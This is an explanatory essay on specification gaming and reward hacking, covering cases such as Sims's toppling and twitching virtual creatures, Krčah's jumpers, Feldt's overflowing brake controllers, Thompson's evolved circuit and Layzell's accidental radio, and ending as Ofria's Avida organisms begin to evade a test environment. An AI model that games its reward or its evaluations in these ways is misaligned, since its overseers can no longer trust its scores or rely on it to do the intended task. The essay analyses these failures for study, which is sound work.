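# Specification gaming in digital evolution and early reinforcement learning, and what it shows about machine agency

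## What is specification gaming, and how can a system exploit a loophole without intending to?

Learning programs sometimes score very well on a task without doing it. An early case comes from Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher who in 1994 published work on breeding virtual creatures in a simulated physical world. Sims hoped they would evolve clever limbs or a snake-like crawl. His program scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and bred from the fastest. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that this produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. They scored well because falling is briefly fast and the program measured only speed.

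*Specification gaming*, a 2020 post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, defines the term as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its first example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm according to the height of the red block's bottom face. Turning the block upside down was easier than picking it up and placing it on the blue one, so the arm flipped it over and collected the reward.

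"Specification" here means the objective as the designers actually implemented it, along with the environment and the rules in which the program earns its score. An "exploit" is a behaviour that scores highly in a way the designers didn't intend, and the word doesn't imply a plan. When the objective is a reward, most writers call specification gaming "reward hacking", though usage is inconsistent. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first equates the two terms and then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking.

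### How a program gets better at a score

Sims used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with a population of candidates stored as data. Each of his candidates was a description of a body and the circuitry that drives its joints. The program runs every candidate and scores it with a formula called the fitness function. It discards the low scorers and copies the high scorers, making small random changes to the copies or splicing two parents together. Then it scores the new population and repeats the process. Sims typically kept 300 creatures at a time, let the best fifth survive, gave the survivors offspring in proportion to their scores, and ran this for 50 to 100 generations.

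A loop like that could produce creatures that topple instead of walking. Suppose one creature in an early generation is a little taller than the rest, and falls. It covers more ground in its ten seconds than a squat creature twitching on the spot, so the program makes more copies of it, and random changes make some of those copies taller still. Nothing in the loop represents walking, and what Sims hoped for affected it only through his choice of how to compute the score.

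Reinforcement learning, the other method behind the well-known cases, usually works on a single learner instead of a population. The learner has a policy, a rule (these days usually a neural network) that maps what it observes to what it does. It observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that the designers' reward function computes. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of this type, the adjustment is

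θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the network's weights, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, G for the total reward that followed, and α for a small step size. The gradient term is the direction in which to nudge the weights to make that action more probable. A large G means a big nudge, and a negative G pushes the other way.

The formula has no term for what the designers wanted. They may have had a boat race or a tidy kitchen in mind, but their intent affects the weights only through G. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that the policy optimises the reward as implemented rather than the designer's intent.

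Designers often can't train a system by rewarding only the outcome they want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface, a feat called Ascension. A computer can easily detect Ascension, but it is so rare that a learner rewarded for nothing else gets no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers care about. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents settled in the early levels and killed monsters over and over. The agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable", Dharna and colleagues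 write. On the account above, it is hard to see how they could have known, since the reward was their only feedback and it was going up.

Skalse and colleagues turned the mismatch into a formal definition in 2022. Write J(π) for the reward that a policy π can expect to collect in total, once under the proxy and once under the "true" reward that captures what the designers want. The proxy is unhackable if, for any two policies π and π′,

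J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) implies J_true(π′) ≥ J_true(π).

A proxy reward is unhackable if no policy that does better than another on the proxy does worse on the true reward. If any pair of policies breaks this rule, the proxy is hackable, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that most reward functions in practical use are hackable to some degree. The definition refers to two reward functions and a set of policies. The true reward represents the designers' purpose, but whether the proxy is hackable does not depend on whether the policy has a purpose.

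### Where an intention might be

Here, an intention is an internal state that represents an outcome and guides action toward it. In a case like Sims's, an intention could belong to the designers, the search process (the evolutionary or learning algorithm), or the creature or policy that the search process produces. People describing these cases often switch among the three, attributing intention to the algorithm when they say "evolution found a way to cheat" and to its product when they say "the creature learned to cheat."

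The designers are the simple part. Sims had an outcome in mind and worked toward it, and falling over wasn't it.

Lehman and colleagues note that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity, while Dharna and colleagues call optimisation "agnostic to human intent". The second claim doesn't show that an evolutionary algorithm lacks intentions, since a burglar is also indifferent to the householder's wishes but still has intentions. A better reason for denying that the algorithm has them is that selection only compares scores candidates have already earned. At no stage does it represent a falling creature and steer toward it. The fitness function is arguably a representation of speed that guides the search, but that would give the algorithm at most the aim of speed. The exploit was the fall, which nothing in the program represented until a creature had already done it.

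Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an algorithm that selects policies for high reward need not produce a policy that wants reward. On his account, reward changes the policy during training, but the policy need not represent reward or care about it. He gives the example of natural selection, which selected animals for passing on their genes but did not produce animals that set out to maximise the spread of their genes. He also points out that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. If the goal in every training run is the only red object in view, a policy that heads for red things does exactly as well as one that heads for the goal.

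Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which include REINFORCE, and readers disputed parts of it when it appeared. Even if the argument is correct, it leaves open whether simple policies have goals of their own, because a policy that doesn't aim at reward may still aim at something else, such as red objects. It does rule out inferring that a system was trying to get rewarded from the fact that training rewarded what it did.

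A system can also have a goal without intending to cheat. To cheat on purpose, it would have to represent what its designers wanted, or at least the rule it was getting around. Sims's creatures had sensors for joint angles, contact and, in some runs, light. It is difficult to see how these could represent what Sims wanted.

People still tell these stories in the language of trickery. Lehman and colleagues write of evolution's "creative mischief" and of creatures that "cheat". In their call for stories, Dharna and colleagues say that AI can seem mischievous, with the qualifier "to anthropomorphize". This language makes the stories quicker to tell, but it isn't evidence about what was inside the program.

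### Bad scores and bad environments

Dharna and colleagues sort exploits into two groups, which need different fixes. In the first, the behaviour is valid under the rules but the score rewards the wrong thing, as with the NetHack agents, so the designers need a new reward function. In the second, the scoring is reasonable but a flaw in the environment, such as a glitch or a missing constraint, lets the agent skip the challenge, so the designers need to fix the bug or add an explicit rule. Two of the categories that Lehman and colleagues use are similar: misspecified fitness functions, which include the falling creatures, and "unintended debugging", which covers exploits of faults in software or hardware.

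The line between a flawed reward and a flawed environment is blurry, as an example from the strategy game StarCraft II shows. The designers of a research benchmark rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One type of enemy had shields that regenerated, and the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, let their shields recover, and then damage the shields again for more reward. The designers could have prevented this either by rewarding wins instead of damage or by stopping the shields from regenerating. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environmental constraints jointly specify the task.

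Krakovna and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at simulator bugs. They describe a simulated robot that was meant to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They think the deeper fault was not the simulator's physics but an assumption about it that the designers didn't know they were making, and that the same sort of mistake can happen without a simulator, for instance in a traffic system whose designers assume that the routing software has no security holes. They therefore count the training environment as part of the task specification.

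Krakovna and colleagues also observe that the same process produces both exploits and welcome surprises, such as Move 37, the unorthodox move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They place the flipped block and Move 37 on one spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell the two sorts of solution apart. For someone testing a learning algorithm, the flipped block is even good news, because the algorithm found a route to high reward. It becomes gaming when someone wanted a stack of blocks. Whether a solution counts as an exploit therefore depends partly on what people wanted from the program, whatever one concludes about what happens inside it.

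### The record and its limits

Most of what we know about these cases comes from collections of stories. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by April 2020. The two collections already mentioned are the fullest written accounts, but the way their editors compiled them limits the conclusions they can support.

Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. The people who had run the experiments supplied the accounts and became co-authors. Only two of the collection's four categories concern exploits; the other two cover results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations or resembled biology. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues extended the effort to the rest of machine learning, presenting 26 anecdotes, 16 newly documented and 10 from the public record.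 Some of these are also plain successes, such as Move 37. They asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and also approached researchers they already knew had a good story.

First-hand testimony of this sort is decent evidence of how an exploit worked. The experimenters had usually traced the mechanism and patched it, and both collections' editors set out to check stories that had previously spread by word of mouth. The testimony is almost useless as evidence of how often exploits happen, because a story reached print only if an experimenter noticed the behaviour and thought it worth telling, and an editor then picked it. The figure of 32 out of 90 is the share of submitted anecdotes that were accepted, and nobody counted the runs in which a creature simply learned to walk.

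Bias can also make exploits look rarer than they are. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers normally fix the bug and publish the experiment that finally worked, so a great many exploits must have gone unrecorded. They say that measuring how often practitioners meet surprises would take a survey, but still conclude that surprise is common. That conclusion deserves weight as the judgement of some fifty people with long experience, but it isn't a measurement. Getting a rate requires fixing the test settings beforehand and counting the exploits, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) did for language models in eight settings, three of them coding tasks.

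The missing rates matter less for the question of intention. One fully understood case is enough to show that a system can exploit a loophole without intending to, though no number of such cases could show that intention is never involved. Actor-network theory and Lucy Suchman's work on situated action suggest one way to argue that intention isn't needed in any case, although few writers in either tradition have discussed these examples. On this view, the gaming is done by the whole arrangement of program, environment and designers, rather than by the program alone.

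## How did evolved creatures exploit errors in physics simulators?

A physics simulator calculates motion in small time steps. At each step it adds up the forces on every object, calculates new speeds and positions, and checks for collisions. The result is always an approximation, and some simulators also contain mistakes. Small errors rarely matter in a single run, but they matter much more when an evolutionary algorithm tests thousands of candidates in the same simulator, because a candidate that happens to gain from an error leaves more copies than its rivals.

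Sims published the details of his virtual creatures system in 1994, including how he stopped the creatures from gaining speed by falling over. The stories of his swimmers and jumpers come from a 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues, which Sims co-authored. Some of the failures were also filmed, and in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) points viewers to "bloopers" that show unexpected methods of cheating.

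### What Sims built

Sims made each creature out of rigid rectangular blocks connected by joints. A creature's genotype, the coded description that the algorithm copied and mutated, was a network of nodes and arrows. Each node specified a block's dimensions, the kind of joint that attached it to its parent block, and how far that joint could turn. An arrow from one node to another attached a block of the second kind to a block of the first. An arrow from a node back to itself produced a chain of similar blocks, like a tail, and two arrows to the same node produced a pair of matching limbs, though the genotype had no labels for legs or heads.

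Each node also held a small control circuit, which evolved along with the body. Sensors supplied numbers such as the angle of a joint. Some processing units added these numbers, compared them, took their sine and so on, while others produced a regular wave without any input. The outputs set the torque, or turning force, at each joint. Sims limited the torque according to the cross-section of the blocks, much as the thickness of a muscle limits its strength.

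Mutation could alter any number in a creature's description, and small changes were more common than large ones. Some improvements were therefore much easier to reach than others. A single mutation could make a creature taller by enlarging a block, whereas walking required several joints to push in the right order. Sims's runs did eventually produce creatures that walked, crawled and hopped.

### Falling over for speed

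Taller creatures could score higher by falling over. If a uniform tower of height L topples flat while its foot stays in place, its centre of mass moves L/2 sideways. Over a ten-second test, its average horizontal speed is L/20, so a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. Some of Sims's creatures also somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

Sims's tall creatures gained speed by toppling, which exploited their starting position rather than an error in the simulator, since a real tower also picks up speed as it falls. A tall creature began the test with potential energy that its own movements hadn't supplied, and the score counted speed from this energy the same as speed from the joints. Sims fixed this by running the simulation before scoring began, with friction and joint forces switched off, until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. Towers collapsed during this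 period, so the speed they gained didn't count.

Sims met the same problem in a second project, where two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and competed to control it. The one closer to the cube after eight simulated seconds got the higher score. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles, in *The Power of Simulation*, describes creatures that grew very tall and won by toppling onto the cube. To prevent this, Sims let the bodies collapse before the contest, as he had for walking. He also started every creature behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so taller creatures had to start further back. Some creatures still reached out while falling forward and landed on top of the cube, but Sims simply listed this as one of the ways they reached it.

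### Twitching for free energy

To simulate water, Sims turned off gravity and added drag that increased with each moving surface's area and speed. Creatures swam by pushing their surfaces against the water, and faster ones scored higher. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures evolved to swim at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. This worked because the simulator used Euler's method, the simplest way to advance a simulation by one step.

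Euler's method takes an object's speed and acceleration at the start of a step and treats both as constant until the end. The error is small if the motion changes slowly. With quick back-and-forth motion, the method can add energy that no force has supplied. A weight on a frictionless spring shows how. Let x be its distance from the resting point, v its speed, h the length of a time step, and w the frequency of the oscillation in radians per second, so that a full cycle takes 2π/w seconds. Euler's method updates the weight as follows:

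x_new = x + h·v

v_new = v − h·w²·x

The energy of the weight, per unit of mass, is E = ½(v² + w²x²). If we put in the new values and multiply out, the terms containing x·v cancel, which leaves

E_new = (1 + w²h²) · E

A real frictionless spring would keep the same energy forever, but one simulated with Euler's method gains a little at every step, and the gain compounds. On a graph of v against w·x, the true motion is a circle. Each step of Euler's method follows the tangent, so it lands slightly outside the circle it started on.

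With a step of h = 0.01 seconds, the energy multiplies by these amounts:

| Frequency w | Per step | After 100 steps (1 second) | After 1,000 steps (10 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0001 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.0025 | 1.28 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 2.7 | about 21,000 |

The slow spring gains about 1% in a second, too little to notice, while the fast one's energy nearly triples. Over ten seconds the difference becomes very large. Longer time steps make the problem worse. At h = 0.05 and w = 10, the energy grows by a quarter at each step and about 87-fold in one second. If a creature's score depends on its speed, and the simulator adds energy to rapid oscillations, then creatures that twitch faster tend to score higher, so selection favours them.

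This calculation illustrates the mechanism and does not reconstruct Sims's code. His swimmers gained energy from their joints and lost it to the water, so their energy wouldn't have followed the formula. Spring-like motion did occur in his simulator, because a spring force pushed back any joint that turned past its limit, but it isn't clear that this drove the twitching.

Sims's published system used a more accurate method, Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg, which calculates the forces several times within each step and adjusts the step's length to limit the estimated error. This was presumably the fix. A standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, from the same family, would lose only about one part in 72 million of the energy per step on the spring with w = 10 and h = 0.01, so twitching would not give a creature free speed.

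### Taking off from a collision error

Sims's jumpers exploited a fault in the simulator's collision code. If two parts of the same body touched corner to corner in a certain way, the simulator threw the creature into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare these creatures to impossibly strong grasshoppers. Hayles describes similar creatures that grew paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves with them, exploiting a bug in how the simulator handled momentum. This may or may not be the same fault.

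Neither method would work in the real world. When a paddle hits the body it belongs to, the two push each other equally hard in opposite directions, so the creature's total momentum stays the same. But suppose a simulator gets the two pushes slightly wrong and applies 10 units forward and only 9 back. Each blow then adds one unit of forward momentum, so a creature that keeps hitting itself keeps accelerating without pushing on anything outside its body.

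After Sims patched these faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics, such as paddling with flippers or swimming like snakes. He warned in 1994, in a passage Hayles quotes, that bugs that leak energy "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures".

### Soft robots and the coarse time step

Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells, some of which contracted like muscle while others provided support. To save computing time, their simulator set the length of its time steps by a rule of thumb. It used longer steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that they would be more stable.

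Lehman and colleagues report that the robots evolved to have only a few cells. Because the simulator's time steps were so long, a robot's lowest cells could be above the ground at one step and some way below it at the next, without the simulator detecting a collision in between. The simulator then applied an upward force to push the cells back out. This threw the robot into the air, and when it came down its cells sank into the ground again and got another push. The resulting vibration carried the robots swiftly across the ground.

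Real ground also pushes back, but it doesn't return more energy than it absorbs. A ball that lands on a rubber mat loses energy as it compresses the mat and gets back at most the same amount. A simulated cell that jumps from above the surface to below it in one time step skips the compression but still gets the push. If the corrective force acts like a spring of stiffness k, a cell at depth d can gain up to ½kd² of energy. A cell moving at speed v can sink by as much as v·h in a time step of length h, so a step ten times as long allows ten times the depth and a hundred times the energy gain. The same reasoning could apply even if Cheney's simulator used a somewhat different force.

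Sims's published simulator guarded against errors like this by shortening the time step whenever a new overlap became too deep. In Cheney's simulator, the length of the time step depended on the robot's body. A mutation that removed cells also made the physics less accurate for that robot, so evolution was in effect changing the environment as well as the robots. The designers had assumed that simple bodies could safely be simulated coarsely, which fits what Krakovna and colleagues call a failure of abstraction.

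Cheney's team fixed the simulator by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the robots' minimum size and changing how it calculated its time step. The project also produced robots that inched along like caterpillars or galloped a little like horses.

### An aircraft brake and a climbable wall

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software engineering researcher, used an evolutionary algorithm to design software that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the plane quickly but smoothly. Feldt expected the algorithm to need many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator.

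Some of the evolved controllers exploited overflow, which happens when a number gets too large for the memory set aside for it. A 16-bit counter, for instance, can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to the maximum takes it back to 0. These controllers produced forces so large that the simulator's calculation overflowed and sometimes gave a force of zero. Feldt's score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot, so a force of zero improved the score, even though the same controller would have subjected a real aircraft to an enormous force.

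Lehman and colleagues call the fault a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers overflow to infinity, not zero, so the error may have come from a conversion to whole numbers.

Unlike the swimmers' loophole, this one can't be reached through gradual improvement. A creature that twitches slightly faster can score slightly higher, so selection can build up this behavior over many generations. Braking slightly harder normally lowers the score, until the force is large enough to overflow the calculation and produce a perfect score. Selection alone would have moved the controllers away from such large forces. Feldt's early, mostly random controllers probably included some that braked with extreme force, which would explain why the perfect scores came so soon.

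Feldt built on this discovery by proposing evolution as a tool for finding bugs in software. His papers became early contributions to a field now known as search-based software engineering.

In NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives (NERO), a video game released in 2005, simulated robots evolve while the game is running. Players put walls around their robots to help them learn to navigate around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in Torque, NERO's game engine, and let them walk up the vertical walls and over the top. When the developers closed the loophole, the robots evolved to walk around the walls. The bug was part of the specification even though it came from ready-made software.

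### Krčah's jumpers

Peter Krčah, a computer scientist in Prague, also bred virtual creatures to jump. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) presents an algorithm that evolves bodies and neural-network controllers together. The algorithm sorts the population into species so that new designs that start out badly have time to improve. Krčah wanted the highest possible jump and had to define "jump" in a way that a computer could measure. Lehman and colleagues describe what went wrong.

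His original score was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally a run produced a tall tower that scored well while standing still. A 29 cm tower would match a typical jumper. If both have their centre of gravity halfway up, a 7 cm jump lifts the 15 cm creature's to 14.5 cm, the same height as the tower's.

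Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that was closest to the ground at the start of the test. A static tower could no longer win, because its lowest block stayed where it was. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as high as before, but when Krčah watched them move, he saw that they weren't jumping.

Each of these creatures had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the test, it kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up into the air. Krčah was measuring the height of the foot, so turning upside down counted as a very high jump, and a longer pole meant a higher score.

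The revised score failed because it identified the lowest block only once, at the start. Sims had scored jumping by the maximum height of a creature's lowest part. If the program identifies the lowest part again at each moment, a somersault gains very little, since the head is near the ground by the time the foot is in the air. But that score also gives full credit to a creature that a collision error has thrown into the air, because every part of its body has left the simulated ground.

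Both of Krčah's exploits came from errors in how he measured jumping, and neither needed a fault in the physics. A real tower also has a high centre of gravity, and a real top-heavy pole can turn over. He noticed the second error only by looking at the creatures, because the scores made his repair look like a great success. Lehman and colleagues recommend that researchers regularly watch their simulated solutions for this reason.

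### One repair after another

Other researchers have also fixed one exploit and then got another. In 1999 and 2000, Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system using a commercial physics engine and ordinary PCs. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* explains that they began by scoring swimmers on how far their centre of mass moved. Many populations got stuck on creatures that gave a single push and then coasted to a halt. Sims had dealt with this by giving more weight to a creature's speed near the end of the test. Taylor and Massey tried something similar, which helped, but populations still got stuck fairly often.

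In other runs, creatures started the test folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey tried other measures of distance, such as how far the least mobile body part had travelled. They concluded that more careful scoring could presumably rule out every unwanted behaviour, but that each added condition took them further from their aim of describing a task in general terms and letting evolution find a solution.

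Taylor and Massey used time steps of 0.05 seconds, and some creatures moved too violently for the physics engine to simulate accurately. Numerical errors accumulated until the creature "exploded", with its parts flying off in random directions. A score based on distance could easily reward this, so they counted the engine's warnings, checked for implausible speeds, and stopped the test of any creature that exceeded the limits. They later tried other engines and found weaknesses in those too.

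Better knowledge of the physics doesn't necessarily prevent these exploits. Lehman and colleagues describe how the computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the football-shaped buckyball. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, but the algorithm returned a solution in which every atom sat at the same point in space. After they patched the model, the next solutions broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

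Hayles uses Sims's repairs to argue for a relational reading of the creatures. She says that Sims, the virtual world, the creatures, the computer and the people watching the film form a "distributed cognitive system", and that the simulation's meaning comes from their interaction. The repairs support part of this reading, because what the creatures became depended on what Sims noticed and disliked as well as on mutation and physics. The repairs don't show that the creatures were cognitive actors in their own right, though Hayles describes every actor in the system that way. She grants that the creatures, unlike the programmer, may have no motives or intentions.

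### How selection amplifies an error

In all these cases, some feature of the candidates went along with a higher score for a reason the designers hadn't foreseen, and selection made the feature more common. A standard result from evolutionary biology, a simple form of the Price equation, describes this exactly. Let s be a candidate's score and z any feature that it passes on, such as how fast it twitches or how tall it is. If candidates leave offspring in proportion to their scores, and the offspring are exact copies, then in one generation

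change in average z = Cov(s, z) / average s

The covariance, Cov(s, z), is positive when candidates with more of the feature tend to score higher. Real algorithms add mutation and choose parents in various ways, but selection still acts through the link between the feature and the score. The equation doesn't include the reason for that link, so the effect on the next generation is the same whether a swimmer scores well because it has a strong stroke or because an error in the simulator adds energy to its motion.

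Exploits also spread quickly. Suppose one creature in a population of 300 exploits a bug and scores twice as much as each of the others. With exact copying, the ratio of exploiters to the rest doubles every generation. After twelve generations, a fraction of one of Sims's runs, the ratio has risen from 1:299 to 4,096:299, and about 93% of the population depends on the bug.

An error that doesn't correlate with the score has no such effect. If a bug gives every creature the same bonus, for example, the covariance is zero and the bug doesn't affect selection. Mutation must also be able to produce the feature that triggers the error. Sims's "inevitably" is therefore too strong as a general rule, and nobody has counted the simulator bugs that evolving creatures never exploited.

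The web page *Genetic Robots*, a programmer's account of a similar project, suggests a fix that targets the correlation itself. The project's early results included a tall stick that fell over, and attempts to "micro-manage the goals" only led to other kinds of cheating. In hindsight, the programmer advises ignoring the first part of each machine's life and varying unimportant settings such as gravity from one generation to the next, so that tricks that depend on one setting stop working.

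A candidate does not have to detect a simulator error to exploit it. Sims's swimmers had no sensor that measured the energy the simulator wrongly added. Feldt's overflow happened inside the simulator's force calculation, and selection kept the controllers that caused it only because they scored well. Krčah's towers didn't have to move. They scored well because they were tall, and would have scored just as well without their controllers.

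## What did evolution exploit in real circuits, test suites and screening procedures?

An evolutionary algorithm can test each candidate circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator, so errors in simulated physics can't affect the result. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex did this in the 1990s. The circuit he got relied on properties of silicon that engineers normally try to keep out of their designs.

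### Thompson's tone detector

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be set by software. Thompson's algorithm controlled a corner of 10 by 10 cells, each of which could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass the result on. The algorithm mutated and recombined strings of 1,800 bits, each describing a complete arrangement of the cells.

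The circuit had to distinguish two square waves, one at 1 kHz (1,000 cycles a second) and one at 10 kHz. Ideally, it would output 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Thompson gave it neither a clock nor a resistor and capacitor to time the input, either of which would have made the task easy. A signal passes through one of these cells in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Thompson reports that many people thought the task was impossible.

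To score a circuit, Thompson played it ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, and added up its output voltage over each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

| k₁ · (total for 1 kHz) − k₂ · (total for 10 kHz) |

Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ to remove an exploit. A useless circuit that simply copied its input should have produced equal totals for the two tones, but the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to each. With both constants set to 1, copying earned a small score, and evolution got stuck on such circuits. Thompson's values gave copying a score of zero.

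The best of Thompson's 50 random starting circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit was more or less copying the tone. By generation 1,400, its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with waveforms that would look absurd to a digital designer. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson chose the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final circuit. The run lasted two to three weeks.

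The odd waveforms arose because a logic gate is physically a small group of transistors. Its designers expect it to output 0 or 1, but Thompson's score didn't require that inside the circuit, so voltages in between could contribute too.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. Only about half had any connected path to the output. He held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells that he couldn't hold constant without hurting performance, and a few of them had no connected path to the output. Holding most of these few constant had only small effects, such as stray pulses or a short delay. In one case performance collapsed, although no other cell used that cell's own result and only two working connections passed through it. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring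 or through electromagnetic coupling.

Thompson's circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C range it had experienced during evolution. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output for one of the tones pulsed briefly to the wrong voltage. This is less sensitivity to temperature than Lehman and colleagues describe. They write that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's particular temperature and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of one chip.

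He also reports no test on a second chip. He moved the final population to another region of the same chip, where the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit depended on the region where it had evolved, but evolution could easily adapt it to another.

It's debatable whether this was specification gaming. Thompson wanted a circuit that separated the tones and deliberately left evolution free to use whatever the silicon could do, so Lehman and colleagues class the result as a valid solution. But if a manufacturer had wanted a design for thousands of chips, the same circuit would have passed the test without being what they needed. To address this, Thompson planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures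 and supply voltages, so that a circuit tied to one set of conditions would score badly.

### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell used a similar approach to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal without any input. Engineers usually set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor that charges and discharges through a resistor. Layzell provided no capacitors, but Thompson's circuit had suggested that evolution could use stray capacitance, the slight ability of wires and other components to store charge. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the experiment, which connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches and had a target frequency of 25 kHz.

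A network of transistors oscillates only if its voltages are set precisely, and random circuits almost never meet that condition. When Layzell rewarded nothing but oscillation, evolution had nowhere to start. He therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise. The score was

a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)  if f was above 60 Hz

a  otherwise

Here a is the average strength of the output, f its average frequency, and k a constant. The equipment took 20 samples, a ten-thousandth of a second apart, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among them. Their ratio penalises a signal whose frequency varies. Layzell had foreseen that a circuit might pick up a signal from its surroundings, so he set the 60 Hz limit to exclude the hum of the British mains supply, which is at 50 Hz.

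Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance needed to respond to such faint signals. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose if someone held a hand nearby.

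A complete diagram of the transistors and switches would not explain such a circuit's score. An engineer could use it to work out how strongly the circuit amplifies a signal, but the output frequency depends on the input frequency, so f, f_min and f_max depended on the computers in the room. With those computers switched off, the same wiring would presumably have lost most of its reward for frequency. The computers alone don't explain the score either, since every circuit Layzell tested in that room was exposed to their signals and only some amplified them.

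The test was also too short to show how the radio signal fluctuated over longer periods. Twenty samples covered just 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at 25 kHz, and a signal that held steady for that long counted as a steady oscillation. In a longer test, a signal that wandered between 20 and 30 kHz, for example, would have kept only two-thirds of its frequency reward.

Layzell could have got rid of the radios by shielding the board or sampling for longer. He could also have set a minimum signal strength, since the real oscillators produced at least 100 millivolts and the radios only 10 to 50. Another option was to stop rewarding noise, but then evolution might never have found an oscillator.

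Some of the successful oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, Layzell's circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground. So we can't tell the exploits from the successes by whether they depended on their surroundings. The radios were exploits because Layzell wanted a circuit that generated its own signal, and they picked one up instead.

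Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio, which they saw as a new kind of sensor that no one had designed. They compared it to a device that the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask grew iron threads in a chemical solution by passing current through it, and increased the current when the threads behaved as he wished. In about half a day, the system could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

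They also argue that a simulation could hardly produce a new sensor in this way, because its programmer must decide in advance which features of the environment can affect the device. That seems right for sensors, but a simulation can still contain effects its programmer didn't intend. Sims's swimmers, for example, got energy from a numerical error.

### Playing dead in the test environment

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, works with Avida, a system in which the organisms are short programs that copy themselves, sometimes with mutations. Organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, so selection happens without a formula to choose the winners. Avida can also give the organisms numbers and speed up those that perform useful operations on them, such as addition. A mutation that improves an organism's arithmetic can then help it spread.

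Ofria was studying evolution at high mutation rates, where an organism can do well by copying itself quickly or by having a program that mutations rarely break. He wanted to study the second advantage separately, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving.

Ofria's system paused whenever a mutation occurred and ran the mutant in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population. Replication rates held steady at first, as Ofria expected, but then they began to rise.

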